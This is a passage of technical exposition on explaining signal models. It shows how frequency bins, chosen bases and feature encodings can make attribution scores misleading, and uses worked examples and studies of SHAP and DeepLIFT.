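Even when frequency is the right unit, the available bins may not include the frequency that matters. The invented bearing has a strike rate of 75 Hz, but the nearest bins for its window are at 72 and 76 Hz. About 81% of the energy of a steady 75 Hz oscillation goes to the 76 Hz bin, 9% to the 72 Hz bin, and the rest to bins further away. If a detector were tuned to exactly 75 Hz, its importance scores would be split about the same way, so a reader might think it responds to several frequencies.

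Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, avoid fixed frequency bins by fitting functions whose frequencies can take any value. Their library of functions also includes trends, steps, bumps and square waves. They tested their method on an artificial signal whose frequencies fell between those of a fixed Fourier grid. A standard method using that grid had a mean squared error of 0.36, while theirs had an error of 0.00007. On real traffic counts, their method represented the daily pattern as a square wave that is high for 76% of the day, which matches the split between busy days and quiet nights.

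The method only decomposes signals, but one could combine it with attribution to explain a network. The fitted components and the remainder add up to the signal, so one could treat their weights as the model's inputs and score them.

This would bring a new risk of choosing nearly identical components. On exchange-rate data, one of the competing methods chose such components and gave them large weights that mostly cancelled each other. These components could receive huge scores of opposite sign even if the group as a whole hardly affected the output. *FreqLens*, which learns its frequencies during training, includes a penalty to keep them from converging on the same value. Janssen and colleagues warn against treating components of real signals as true physical causes. If the library lacks the right shape, the method fits the best one available.

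### Clean maps of the wrong property

Kechris and colleagues warn that if a user of their method chooses a basis because of a mistaken belief about the signal, the resulting map can look clean but be misleading.

Suppose an engineer expects gradual wear and therefore splits a sensor's signal into a straight-line trend and a remainder. The model subtracts the average of the first half of the window from the average of the second half. The sensor slips in its mounting and its reading jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through the window, so the model outputs 1. The best-fitting straight line through this jump rises by 1.5 over the window. With a reference of zero, the trend scores 0.75 and the remainder 0.25. These scores sum to the model's output and are easy to read, but they would lead the engineer to look for wear that does not exist, whereas a plot of the raw signal would have shown the jump.

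A familiar basis can also differ from the one in which the model computes. For example, a model might measure steepness by outputting the largest difference between neighbouring samples. For a cosine of amplitude 1 at bin 50, it outputs about 0.31, and the frequency map puts the entire score on bin 50 and its mirror image. But a cosine of amplitude 2 at bin 25 also gives about 0.31, because it is just as steep.

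Trained networks can behave similarly. Rezaei and colleagues fed networks single sine waves of varying frequency and strength and recorded the responses. In convolutional networks, a weak fast wave and a strong slow wave could produce nearly the same response. DeepLIFT sometimes highlighted a frequency that the researchers had added to the training signals as a distraction. The researchers consider those scores correct because the network did respond to that frequency.

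The best defence of attributions in a chosen basis is that they can correctly describe how a model's output depends on the components of a particular signal. The score on bin 50 does this for the steepness model, even though the model never computes a frequency. But a reader who took the score as a description of the mechanism, and concluded that the model detects bin 50, would wrongly expect no response to the cosine at bin 25. Kechris and colleagues accordingly caution that their maps are not definitive proof of how a model behaves.

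Importance scores also depend on representation in tabular data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies tables where, for example, age can be encoded as a number or a range. Changing the encoding altered the predicted class in only 0.8–5.8% of cases, but the SHAP attribution changed materially in a large majority of cases. The study also measured how much the explanations vary when nothing changes, to separate random variation from the effect of the encoding. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out the problem in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. An invertible transform changes the scores without changing any prediction, so anyone who publishes scores should state the basis and the reference input.

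A sweep like the one Rezaei and colleagues ran can test whether a model's sensitivity to a feature reveals how the model works. If the sweep varied only the frequency, at a fixed amplitude, the steepness model would look like a detector of fast oscillations. Varying the amplitude as well would show that doubling it compensates for halving the frequency. A sweep over 50 frequencies and 20 amplitudes takes only 1,000 runs of the network.
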